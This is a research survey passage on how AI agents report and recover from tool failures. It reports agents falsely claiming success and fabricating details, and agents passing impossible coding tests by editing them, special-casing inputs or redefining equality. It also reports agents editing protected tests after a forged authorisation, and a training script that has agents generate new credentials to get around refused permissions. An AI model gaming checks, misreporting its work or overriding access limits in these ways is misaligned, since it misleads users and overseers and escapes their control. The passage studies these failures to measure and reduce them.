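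In the first three models tested (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3), false success was near zero under neutral wording and stayed there when the request added urgency or an expected answer. Under forced choice it reached 85.0%. Requests to conceal the failure also produced many false claims. The paper gives no exact rate for them, but the overall rate of 28.5% across five equally large groups implies a rate of at most 57.5%, and probably not far below it.

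The effect of pressure is known less precisely than these figures suggest, because Zhu, Xie and colleagues wrote different tasks for each condition instead of rewording the same ones. Still, the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a jump from near zero to 85%. The jump also suggests that a neutral test can miss most of the problem. When the user demands a choice or a cover-up, obeying the user conflicts with reporting honestly.

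The researchers then compared three sets of instructions on six models and 3,600 replies:

| Outcome | No special instruction (%) | Told to be transparent (%) | Required evidence fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Useful reply | 74.9 | 89.2 | 98.8 |

The last set required the model to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. It worked well on every model. The general request for transparency was less consistent, cutting false success from 34.0% to 3.0% in Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 26.5% to 20.5% in Nemotron. Every tool call failed in these tests, as in Sethi and colleagues' test of the retrieval-status line, so the results can't show whether requiring the four fields makes a model reject good data.

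Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of false success, at 6.0%, but it fabricated more often than any other model in RetryRealistic. RetryRealistic includes silent faults and several steps of work, whereas in this test the model sees the failure and only has to report it. A good score on one is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the other.

### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

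With most requests, a researcher has to judge whether the model's answer was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using coding tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. Each task has a written specification and automatic tests, which the researchers change so that they contradict the specification. The agent's instructions put the specification first and forbid changes to the tests. If its code passes anyway, the agent must have taken a shortcut, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

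The researchers alter the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected value. In one task, for example, a correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different result for the same input, so the added test contradicts both the original test and the specification.

Agents passed these tests by editing them, writing special cases for the tested inputs, redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counting calls so that the same input could give different results.

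The 2025 cheating rates varied widely with the setting. Among tasks built from the multi-file software repairs in SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of those conflicting tasks, and o3 on 49%. But GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems.

More recent results on the LiveCodeBench version come from Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*:

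| Model | One-off tasks passed | All impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

No model passed a conflicting task, because all the cheating consisted of special cases, which can satisfy a single altered test but not two contradictory ones. Comparing Sonnet's 43% with GPT-5's 2.9% is less reliable than comparing models within the table, because Ghosh's agents had tools for editing files and running commands, while the GPT-5 figure comes from a set-up without tools. Within the table, Sonnet cheated far more than both the stronger Opus and the smaller Haiku, so the tendency to cheat doesn't simply rise or fall with ability.

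Training can raise the cheating rate. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) measured a rate of 3% on these LiveCodeBench tasks for the open model gpt-oss-20b, and 38% after RL in coding environments that rewarded shortcuts.

### What changes the rate of cheating

Prompt wording also has a large effect. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any flawed tests. The same approach reduced cheating less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, from 66% with a looser prompt to 54% with the strict one.

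On those tasks, giving agents a way to stop worked better. The researchers told them they could flag a faulty task for a person, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the default set-up, an agent that failed the tests received more feedback and had to keep working, so some of the cheating seems to have occurred because agents had no accepted way to stop.

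Ghosh tested several one-sentence additions to Sonnet 5.5's instructions. With no added sentence, the model cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks. It cheated on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when told that a person would review the work, and on 6 when told only that the session was recorded. When told not to write special cases for the tests, it cheated on 1. The model's success on ordinary tasks hardly changed, but the study included only 30 of them, too few to rule out a small loss.

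Ghosh also asked the agents for a final report on what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 cases of cheating examined, the agents described the special case in their reports. While working, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no visible text. The models could describe the shortcut accurately, but nothing in the ordinary run prompted them to do so. Ghosh's question encouraged disclosure, so agents may disclose less in reports they write unprompted.

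### When agents stop, escalate or continue

An agent that avoids a shortcut must still choose whether to stop, ask a person to step in or carry on with whatever part of the task it can do. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, studied this choice with seven SWE-bench repairs, each containing a real bug that the agent can fix and a contradictory test that it can't satisfy. Zhang's agents learned of the contradiction in the first message, unlike those in ImpossibleBench. They could end by stopping or refusing, and could also escalate to a human.

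Two sets of instructions forbade editing the tests. Zhang's own strict version spelled out that the tests were outside the agent's scope but didn't say how to end the task. The version adapted from ImpossibleBench told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test. With no further information, the agents escalated in these numbers of runs:

| Agent | Strict wording, limited tools | Strict wording, open tools | ImpossibleBench wording, limited tools |
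|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The clearest result is that Fable switched from always escalating to never escalating because it followed the word "stop" literally. Sol mostly kept to the repair and escalated little under either wording. Stopping and escalating both leave the tests intact, but only escalating ensures that somebody learns about the contradiction, so developers who want honest failure reports should ask for a report as well as a halt.

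Zhang also varied what the agents were told about permission. No agent edited the tests after being told that another agent had done so, whether or not that agent had been punished. Some did after receiving a forged message claiming that a person in charge had authorised the edit. Sol edited the tests in two of seven runs when it had a full command line and text editor, and in none of seven with more limited tools. Gemini edited them in one of five runs under the ImpossibleBench wording, then undid the change on its next turn. Fable did not edit them in any run.

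There were too few runs to give reliable rates, so these counts are only examples of behaviour. They also can't show that newer models have stopped taking the shortcuts seen in 2025, because Zhang counted only edits to the tests, announced the contradiction in advance and didn't require a pass to end the run.

### Partial answers

Some partial answers are both honest and useful, such as a clearly labelled half-year total from the truncated sales file. The dog owner would get more from "multiply her weight in kilograms by 5" than from "I don't know". Current tests mostly don't distinguish such replies from less useful ones.

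AbstentionBench counts partial answers as abstention, so the dosing formula and a bare "I don't know" get the same label. This yes-or-no label doesn't measure how much the user learned. Failure-Transparent Agents does better by scoring usefulness separately from false claims, but it has no tasks in which the agent obtains only part of the evidence.

ImpossibleBench's scoring has a similar limitation. An agent that writes a correct function and explains why one test is wrong gets the same cheating score, zero, as an agent that submits nothing. An agent that adds a special case and discloses it counts the same as one that hides it. In Zhang's repair tasks, an agent can partly succeed by fixing the real bug before escalating, but the published counts cover how agents responded to the forbidden edit, not whether they left a working fix.

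This gap matters if developers use such scores as training rewards. A reward based only on whether the model abstained would be as high for "I don't know" as for the half-year total with a clear warning, and "I don't know" takes far less work.

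## Can a model learn to recover from written examples of failure?

With supervised fine-tuning, a developer can teach a model to handle failure by adding transcripts in which a tool breaks and the agent responds sensibly, without having to design a reward. Models trained this way recover more often. However, in the main study of the method, much of the improvement came from a list of remedies that the agent consulted while working. Fixed examples may also become less relevant as training changes the mistakes a model makes.

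### Writing the recoveries

Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *PALADIN*, first released in September 2025, trained four open models on more than 50,000 records of tool use. They started from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks, and produced each failure record in four steps:

1. A program finds the first tool failure in the record. The researchers injected many of these failures themselves, including timeouts, rate limits and malformed results.
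2. The program cuts the record off at that point.
3. GPT-5 receives the task, the available tools, the conversation so far and the error, along with advice on handling that kind of error. It writes the rest of the record and labels each corrective step "Recovery:".
4. The record ends with an answer or with an explanation of why the agent could not complete the task.

About 80% of the final records contain failures. The rest show tools working normally, so that the model keeps its ordinary skills.

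The advice comes from a "recovery dictionary" of more than 50 kinds of failure, which the researchers compiled from developer forums, technical documentation and earlier research. The written examples teach fallback as well as recovery. After a server error, for example, the agent should retry at increasing intervals, then stop and report the problem if three or four attempts fail. After being refused permission, it should stop and report the problem without retrying.

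The advice is not always consistent, though. A longer script in the same dictionary covers refused permissions together with login errors, and has the agent refresh its access tokens and later generate new credentials. An agent that learned this could work around a restriction someone set on purpose.

Vuddanti and colleagues also trained models on the injected failures without GPT-5's continuations. They report, without giving figures, that these models tended to retry once and often failed to switch tools when they should have. The training needed to include examples of what to do after a failure.

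### Extra weight on the recovery steps

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the words in its examples. PALADIN's loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{rec}}$$

The first term, $L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second, $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$, is the same loss computed only on the text that follows a "Recovery:" label, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ is 1, a word in a recovery step counts twice as much as a word elsewhere. Without the second term, routine steps could dominate the training, since a long record may contain only one or two corrections.

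### Looking up a remedy at run time

PALADIN also helps the agent while it works. It stores at least 55 example failures, each paired with a recovery action. When a tool call fails, the system finds the stored failure most similar to the new one:

$$f_{\mathrm{ref}} = \arg\min_{f_i} \, d(f_{\mathrm{obs}}, f_i)$$

Here $f_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the failure the agent has just encountered, $f_i$ is a stored example, and $d$ measures how different their error signatures are. The agent then carries out the action paired with the closest example. If that example is a rate-limit error, for instance, the agent waits for as long as the service specifies and tries again.

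The lookup begins only after the system detects an error. If a sales file stops in June, the lookup can't help unless the system first detects that half the year is missing.

### Four measures of recovery

Vuddanti and colleagues score agents on four measures, all of which are better when higher:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Failures recovered ÷ failures encountered |
| Task success rate | Successful tasks ÷ all tasks |
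| Catastrophic success rate | 1 − (false claims of success ÷ all failures) |
| Efficiency score | 1 ÷ average number of steps per task |

The name "catastrophic success rate" is misleading, because a high score means the agent rarely claimed a success it hadn't achieved. The code page for *PALADIN* gives the same formula but marks lower scores as better and lists a score of 0.03. Under the formula, that score would mean the agent falsely claimed success after 97% of failures, so the page presumably lists the share of false claims instead.

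The main test, PaladinEval, injects one failure into each faulted task. These are the results for two of the four models:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Trained on successes only | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Recovery rate (%) | 23.75 | 32.76 | 89.68 |
| | Task success rate (%) | 23.62 | 57.40 | 78.38 |
| | Catastrophic success rate (%) | 29.00 | 68.37 | 82.55 |
| | Efficiency score | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.312 |
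| Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery rate (%) | 21.83 | 49.20 | 79.77 |
| | Task success rate (%) | 17.46 | 47.26 | 78.72 |
| | Catastrophic success rate (%) | 17.58 | 65.47 | 80.73 |
| | Efficiency score | 0.427 | 0.209 | 0.323 |

Training on successes alone raised Gemma's task success by 34 percentage points but its recovery rate by only 9, as one would expect if the examples never showed what to do after a failure. But Llama's recovery rate rose by 27 points, so ordinary tool practice can help with recovery too. PALADIN's gains came with some loss of speed, as Gemma's efficiency score implies about 3.2 steps per task, up from 2.1 before training.

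The measures barely cover honest failure, because none counts how often an agent avoids a false claim by stopping and reporting a problem. *Bench2Robust* (2026) notes that PALADIN also doesn't control whether a scenario can be solved, which makes it hard to tell a sensible stop from giving up too early.

With PALADIN, Gemma recovered from 89.68% of failures, but its catastrophic success rate implies that it falsely claimed success after 17.45%. These add up to 107%, so unless the two rates cover different sets of failures, the grader counted at least 7% of failures as both recovered and falsely reported as successes. "Recovered" therefore doesn't seem to require completing the task correctly.

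### How much comes from the training?

The results above combine training with the lookup. Vuddanti and colleagues also tested the trained models without the lookup. In a third comparison, which they call CRITIC, a second model checks each of an untrained model's tool calls for errors and, 70% of the time, can offer it stored recovery actions to choose from.

| Recovery rate (%) | Untrained | Training only | Stored actions only (CRITIC) | Training and lookup |
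|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 61.4 | 76.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 73.3 | 81.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 48.6 | 63.4 | 79.8 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 | 96.1 |

Training alone added between 27 and 38 points. Stored actions without training did better for all four models, and using both gave the best results. A developer who can add a list of stored actions to the program around a model might get much of the benefit without training the model.

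The lookup also had an advantage in this test. The dictionary already covered the kinds of errors that were injected, so the agent could often retrieve advice written for the exact failure it faced.

GPT-5's many roles make the absolute scores hard to trust. It wrote the recoveries for training, assigned the faults in the test, simulated the tools and graded the results. A retry worked if the simulation returned a good result, so the scores don't show how often the same retry would work on a real service. The trained models also learned to imitate GPT-5's recoveries, which may have made GPT-5 more likely to grade their answers as correct. The project's settings make the grader's verdicts repeatable but don't ensure that they are correct. Gurram found that model judges missed most of the effect of an inserted error, which is a reason for caution here.

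### Errors outside the dictionary

Vuddanti and colleagues say that PALADIN generalises to failures it has never seen. As evidence, the main text says that Llama's recovery rate rose from 21.8% to 79.8%. To rounding, those are the figures from the main test, where the dictionary covered the errors. The results for new errors are in the appendix:

| Recovery rate (%) | Main test | Errors not in the dictionary | Share retained |
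|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.8 | 87.4 | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 94.7 | 91.4 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 71.6 | 90% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 97% |

Llama's recovery rate on new errors was 71.6%, which contradicts the claim that every model stayed above 79%. The drops are otherwise small. Models kept an average of 95.2% of their recovery rate when the errors were new, which matches the headline figure for performance on "unseen tool APIs". The headline figure is therefore a ratio between scores on two tests, and it seems to describe new errors more than new tools.

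These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the training itself generalises. PALADIN's lookup can match a new error to a similar stored one, so some of the retained performance may come from the dictionary. The appendix also doesn't report how untrained models handle the new errors, so we can't tell how much PALADIN improved recovery from them.

### When fixed examples stop matching the model

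A timeout looks the same to every model, but many failed tool calls come from the model's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong function or leaving out a required argument. These mistakes change as training continues, so a fixed set of corrections covers fewer of them. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods that collect their corrections in advance.

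Some evidence from agents that operate a computer through its screen suggests that it matters whose mistakes the training examples show. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on different sets of 100,000 examples, then tested whether it could finish tasks after an error had occurred. The model succeeded in 10.4% of cases when trained only on ordinary human demonstrations. Replacing a tenth of these with examples of people correcting human errors raised the success rate to 11.5%, while replacing them with recoveries from AI agents' errors raised it to 19.5%.

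The agents that made those errors were different models from the one being trained. The result therefore supports using realistic agent errors, but it doesn't show that examples become less useful as a model changes.

Bu and colleagues also found that too much recovery data can hurt performance. When recovery steps made up 10% of the training data, the model completed 21.4% of tasks on a general computer-use benchmark. At 30%, it completed 14.8%, fewer than with no recovery steps. PALADIN's 80% isn't directly comparable because it is a share of whole records, which also contain many routine steps.

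### Practising on fresh mistakes

Fission-GRPO, released in January 2026, addresses the objection by turning the model's latest errors into new practice tasks. It adds two stages to GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each attempt at a task by comparing it with other attempts at the same task.

In the first stage, the model makes eight attempts at a request, and GRPO updates it as usual. The model earns reward for choosing the right tool and arguments, using the correct format and keeping to a suitable length.

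In the second stage, the system collects every attempt with an invalid format or an imperfect tool call and adds an error message to each. A fixed rule supplies the message for format errors. For other errors, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model compares the failed call with the correct one and writes a message like one that real software would return. The original conversation, the failed call and the message form a new practice task.

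In the third stage, the model makes several new attempts at each practice task, and GRPO scores them against one another. The system uses the newest errors first to keep the practice close to the model's current mistakes.

Suppose all eight attempts to book a meeting leave out the time zone. If they all get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Fission-GRPO shows the model one of its failed calls with a message about the time zone and lets it try again. If two of eight new attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the model can now learn from the task.

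Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BFCL v4, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. Qwen3-8B scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. Most of the improvement over GRPO came from recovery. Among tasks in which a call had failed, the share the model went on to complete rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. Success without any error rose by 1.75 points.

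The model scored 44.00% when every mistake got the same generic error message, so specific messages accounted for more than half of the gain. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary GRPO reached only 41.75% with the same number of updates. But another variant, Dr.GRPO, scored 44.88% without any recovery practice, which leaves a lead of less than 2 points over the best alternative.

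The specific messages may also reveal part of the answer. Human annotators judged that 96% of a sample did not reveal any of it, but the researchers' example of an acceptable message is "parameter status expects value OPEN", which includes the correct value. Real software sometimes returns messages this helpful, but its messages are often less helpful.

Fission-GRPO teaches only part of graceful degradation. Every practice task has a correct tool call, and every mistake produces an explicit error message. The model never practises noticing a silent fault or reporting that no solution exists.

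### Combining written recoveries with practice

Zhang and colleagues did not train the same model on a fixed set of written corrections for comparison. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) used both approaches to train a 9-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through the command line.

The researchers first ran the model on synthetic command-line tasks and saved the state of the machine each time it failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from that state and was told that the attempt had failed, but not why. They kept about 10,000 recoveries that passed the task's automatic checks and further quality filters, and used 6,000 of them for fine-tuning. Finally, they ran RL in which the model attempted new tasks and restarted from its own recent failures.

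On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model completed 20.2% of tasks and the fine-tuned one 25.8%. Ordinary GRPO reached 28.0%, and the version with recovery practice reached 34.8%. These results are stronger evidence than PALADIN's because the commands actually ran and programs checked the outcomes. They suggest that written recoveries help and that practice on fresh failures helps further. They don't isolate the effect of staleness, which would require running the same RL from a frozen set of old failures.

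Even after this training, the model recovered from at most 32% of errors in four of the five categories that Xie and colleagues examined. The exception was incorrect tool use.

### Recoveries the model never finds

Practice is also limited, because RL can only reinforce a recovery that the model sometimes produces. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this using ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as finding and heating an egg. They looked for pivotal mistakes, which are actions that move the agent further from finishing the task or make it impossible to finish.

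Most of these mistakes were recoverable. When the researchers replayed Qwen3-8B's failed attempts from the mistake onwards, it succeeded only 8% of the time. When they left the mistake in place but supplied the best action for the next two turns, it succeeded 58% of the time.

The model rarely found those actions itself. He and colleagues trained it with on-policy distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information scores every word of the model's own attempts. The overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. At each of those mistakes, the trained model still gave the best action a probability below 1%. A group of eight attempts would usually not include that action, so there would be nothing to reward.

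One solution returns to written examples, but bases them on the mistakes the model currently makes. A teacher model reads each attempt, identifies likely mistakes and suggests a better action for the turns that follow. Given this hint, a copy of the student model writes a response leading to that action, and the student learns to produce the response without the hint. In replays of the same pivotal mistakes, the trained model recovered about nine times as often as the original and more than three times as often as the model trained with standard distillation.

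This suggests that written guidance still helps when practice alone can't produce a recovery. But the teacher always names a next step towards completing the task, so the model isn't shown when to stop.

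## What happens when faults are injected during reinforcement learning?

Fission-GRPO and similar methods give a model practice on its own mistakes. Developers can also break the model's tools during RL so that it practises on faults it didn't cause. Models trained this way usually complete more tasks when tools fail, with little or no loss when the tools work. But the gains are modest, and in *Bench2Robust*, advice in the prompt helped more than training did. These experiments also reward a model only for completing a task or getting closer to it, so the model has no incentive to report honestly that it cannot recover.

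### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

*Learning to Act under Noise*, by Chen, Cai and colleagues, describes NoisyAgent, a training method released in May 2026. The agents handle customer-service, delivery and travel requests. A language model plays the user and also introduces disturbances, called noise.

With user-side noise, the simulated user may be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details. Tool-side noise alters some tool results by replacing them with errors, cutting them short, or inserting wrong information or unnecessary detail. It includes both explicit and silent faults. The user's underlying goal stays the same, so the noise should make a task harder without making it impossible.

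The model makes dozens of attempts at each task, and noise affects at most half of them. Training begins with no noise at all. The system then tracks the gap between clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks:

$$\Delta = \text{success rate without noise} - \text{success rate with noise}$$

When the gap between the success rates on clean and noisy attempts falls below 0.05, the system makes the noise more frequent and more severe, and applies it to a larger share of attempts. A model that succeeds in 60% of clean attempts and 57% of noisy ones moves up a level, while one at 60% and 45% stays at its current level. Robotics researchers use a related technique called domain randomisation, in which they randomly vary a simulator so that a robot doesn't rely on one version of it.

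### Comparing attempts made under different conditions

GRPO and its relatives score attempts against one another, so when only some attempts face faults, developers have to decide which attempts to compare. NoisyAgent compares clean attempts only with clean ones and noisy attempts only with noisy ones, using each group's mean and standard deviation to calculate the advantages. Suppose four clean attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and four noisy attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The noisy group has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so its one success has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73. If all eight attempts were pooled, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the same success would have an advantage of only +1.

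| Attempt | Advantage, separate groups | Advantage, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +0.58 | +1 |
| Clean failure | −1.73 | −1 |
| Noisy success | +1.73 | +1 |
| Noisy failure | −0.58 | −1 |

Training with separate groups pushes the model hardest towards the attempt that succeeded despite the noise, but only mildly away from failures in conditions where most attempts failed. Pooling the groups gives all successes equal weight and all failures equal weight.

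There is also an argument for pooling. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a paper on models that process images, shows that a pooled advantage has two parts. The first compares an attempt with the others in its own half of the group. The second raises the advantage of every attempt in the more successful half and lowers it by the same amount for every attempt in the less successful half. In the example above, this second part is +0.5 for each clean attempt and −0.5 for each noisy one. According to the paper, it pushes the model towards behaviour that works equally well with and without the disturbance. But it also lowers the advantage of a noisy attempt that the model handled well, even though the model can't control whether its tools break.

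*Bench2Robust* pools its attempts, while NoisyAgent separates them. Neither study tried both, so the evidence doesn't settle which works better.

### What noise adds to ordinary training

Chen and colleagues trained two models and tested them on six kinds of task, each in a clean and a noisy version. The most useful comparison is with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, because NoisyAgent uses the same algorithm and adds the noise. These are the average success rates across the six kinds of task:

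| Model | Test | Untrained (%) | RL without noise (%) | NoisyAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Noisy | 14.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| | Clean | 19.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Noisy | 21.5 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| | Clean | 28.7 | 35.9 | 37.7 |

Ordinary RL produced more than half of the improvement on the noisy tests, presumably because a model that is better at a task also copes better with disturbances. Adding noise during training contributed another 4 to 5 points on those tests and raised scores on the clean tests by 1 to 2 points.

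The improvement doesn't seem to come from more retrying. On noisy retail tasks, the smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per task after NoisyAgent training, compared with 13.7 after ordinary RL. It also wrote about twice as much in its responses. Chen and colleagues looked at 23 retail tasks that NoisyAgent completed and the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had collected all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one case, the agent started recommending desk lamps after the customer had confirmed a return.

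These results have two main limits. The scores combine user-side and tool-side noise, so they can't show how much better the models handle broken tools alone. The training tasks also came from the same two benchmark families as the test tasks, with similar kinds of noise, so the tests measure performance under familiar disturbances.

The Chinese company Meituan, which helped to develop NoisyAgent, had already used the approach in a much larger model. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), by the Meituan LongCat Team, describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained with user and tool noise that increased as the model adapted. The team compared RL with and without it:

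| Test | Before RL (%) | RL without noise (%) | RL with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Ordinary RL improved LongCat's scores on both the clean and noisy versions of VitaBench but made it more dependent on good conditions. Its noisy score was 63% of its clean score before RL, 47% after ordinary RL and 70% after RL with noise. The same pattern is weaker on τ²-Bench and absent in Chen and colleagues' smaller models, where the ratio hardly changed after ordinary RL. Even after RL with noise, LongCat still scored 21 points lower on τ²-Bench when conditions were noisy.

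### When noise disrupts training

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using the smaller model and delivery tasks. The full method reached 21.5% on the noisy test. With noise at a fixed difficulty, the model reached 20.0%, so the gradual schedule made only a small difference. With noise in every attempt, it reached 13.25%, which is worse than training with no noise (16.0%) and barely better than no training (11.75%). The clean attempts seem essential, at least in this set-up.

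*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a 3-billion-parameter agent that plans trips. From the start of RL, every tool call in every attempt had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers tried error rates of up to 10%, then tested the agents with working tools. Rates of up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training became slower and less stable, and the final success rate fell noticeably.

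An error rate of 10% per tool call affects far more than 10% of attempts, because each attempt takes several calls. Planning a trip takes about nine, judging by the example transcripts that Wu and colleagues used to prepare their models. At that length, a 5% rate disturbs about 37% of attempts and a 10% rate about 61%. Wu and colleagues think the agent then completes too few trips to receive useful rewards.

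Their prompt may have made matters worse by telling the agent to treat all tool output as authoritative, which could discourage it from retrying after a message that a tool is unavailable. The final test used only working tools, so it couldn't measure whether the agents trained with more errors had become better at handling them.

### Controlling which recovery is possible

Random faults make it hard to tell good decisions from good luck. An agent that blindly retries will look sensible if the fault happens to clear, while a reasonable retry earns nothing if the fault happens to persist. *Bench2Robust*, released by researchers at Amazon in August 2026, addresses this by assigning each task to one of three scenarios:

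| Scenario | What the system blocks for the whole task | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying works | Nothing | Retry the original tool |
| Switching is needed | One of several equivalent tools | Use another tool |
| Nothing works | Every route to completing the task | Stop and hand the task to a person |

Random faults still occur in all three. Each call to an unblocked tool has a 40% chance of failing in one of nine ways, with at most five random faults per task. Six of the fault types are explicit, such as timeouts and refused logins. The other three are silent: important fields come back empty, a status is out of date, or a number is wrong by 10% to 25%.

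The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks, such as exchanging an item or changing an address, and kept 402 others for testing. Training began with tasks where retrying worked and gradually added the other scenarios. In the final phase, switching was needed in 45% of tasks and nothing worked in 25%.

### Recovery notes in the prompt

An untrained model rarely produces a successful recovery that RL could reinforce. To make recoveries more common, the researchers added notes to the prompt during training, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. The notes contain three kinds of information:

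- An estimate, for each tool and type of fault, of how often the model still completes the task after that fault.
- A list of alternative tools.
- Rules for recovery. For example, the agent should retry at least once, never guess a missing field, and transfer the customer to a person only after trying retries and alternatives.

Each estimate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ counts the tasks that succeeded and $\beta$ those that failed. If both counts start at 1 and the model completes 6 of 10 affected tasks, the estimate is 7/12, or about 58%. The model may have recovered without retrying, so the estimate isn't the chance that a retry will work.

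The researchers then tested the model with and without RL, and with and without the notes in the prompt:

| Qwen3-4B on held-out tasks | Working tools (%) | Faults, standard tools (%) | Faults, extra alternatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notes | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| RL, no notes during the test | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Notes, no RL | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| RL and notes | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

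With the standard tools, RL alone raised success under faults by 6.3 points, so the model retained something after the notes were removed. But the notes alone added 16.8 points, and RL on top of them added another 3.9. PALADIN showed a similar pattern, with stored recovery actions helping more than training. The order was the same for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 33.3% untrained, 37.4% after RL, 39.3% with notes and 41.4% with both.

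Most of the benefit of the notes came from the rules and the list of alternatives. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 tasks, including those used for training, the untrained model passed 23.2%. It passed 33.7% with the rules and the list but no useful estimates, and 37.8% with the estimates added. Updating the estimates after each test task, according to whether the agent had passed, raised this to 41.6%. The scores in the table above also use this updating, which a deployed agent could do only if it were told whether each task had succeeded.

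The published examples suggest that the untrained model often gave up too early. In one, its first call returned garbled output and it immediately transferred the customer to a person, although it could have looked the customer up by email. In another task, the trained model got an error for making too many calls, tried again and did all three things the customer had asked for. Faults also shortened the untrained model's attempts from an average of 11.9 steps to 10.3, which is consistent with giving up early. However, persistence uses more tokens. Under faults, the model used about 70,000 tokens per task without training or notes, and about 117,000 with both.

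Each RL result comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated the tests five times for the smaller model, and the scores under faults with the standard tools varied by only 1 to 2 points. Repeating the tests doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the model again.

### Results by fault type

The notes and the training helped with different faults:

| Fault | Untrained (%) | Notes (%) | RL and notes (%) |
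|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Rate limit | 15.2 | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Malformed response | 11.5 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Login or permission error | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Changed data format | 14.9 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Missing data | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Outdated data | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Wrong data | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The notes helped most with the first four faults, adding 18 to 25 points. This makes sense, because the agent can use an error message to work out which advice applies. The notes helped much less with outdated data and slightly lowered success when data was wrong. Adding RL helped most with login errors, changed formats and wrong data, adding 10 to 13 points each.

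The agent may have scored relatively well on silent faults without noticing them. In this simulation, an explicit fault stops the tool from acting, while a silent fault lets it act and changes only what the agent sees. An agent that misses a wrong price can therefore still complete an exchange correctly. The score, like Kraishan's measure of recovery, doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer.

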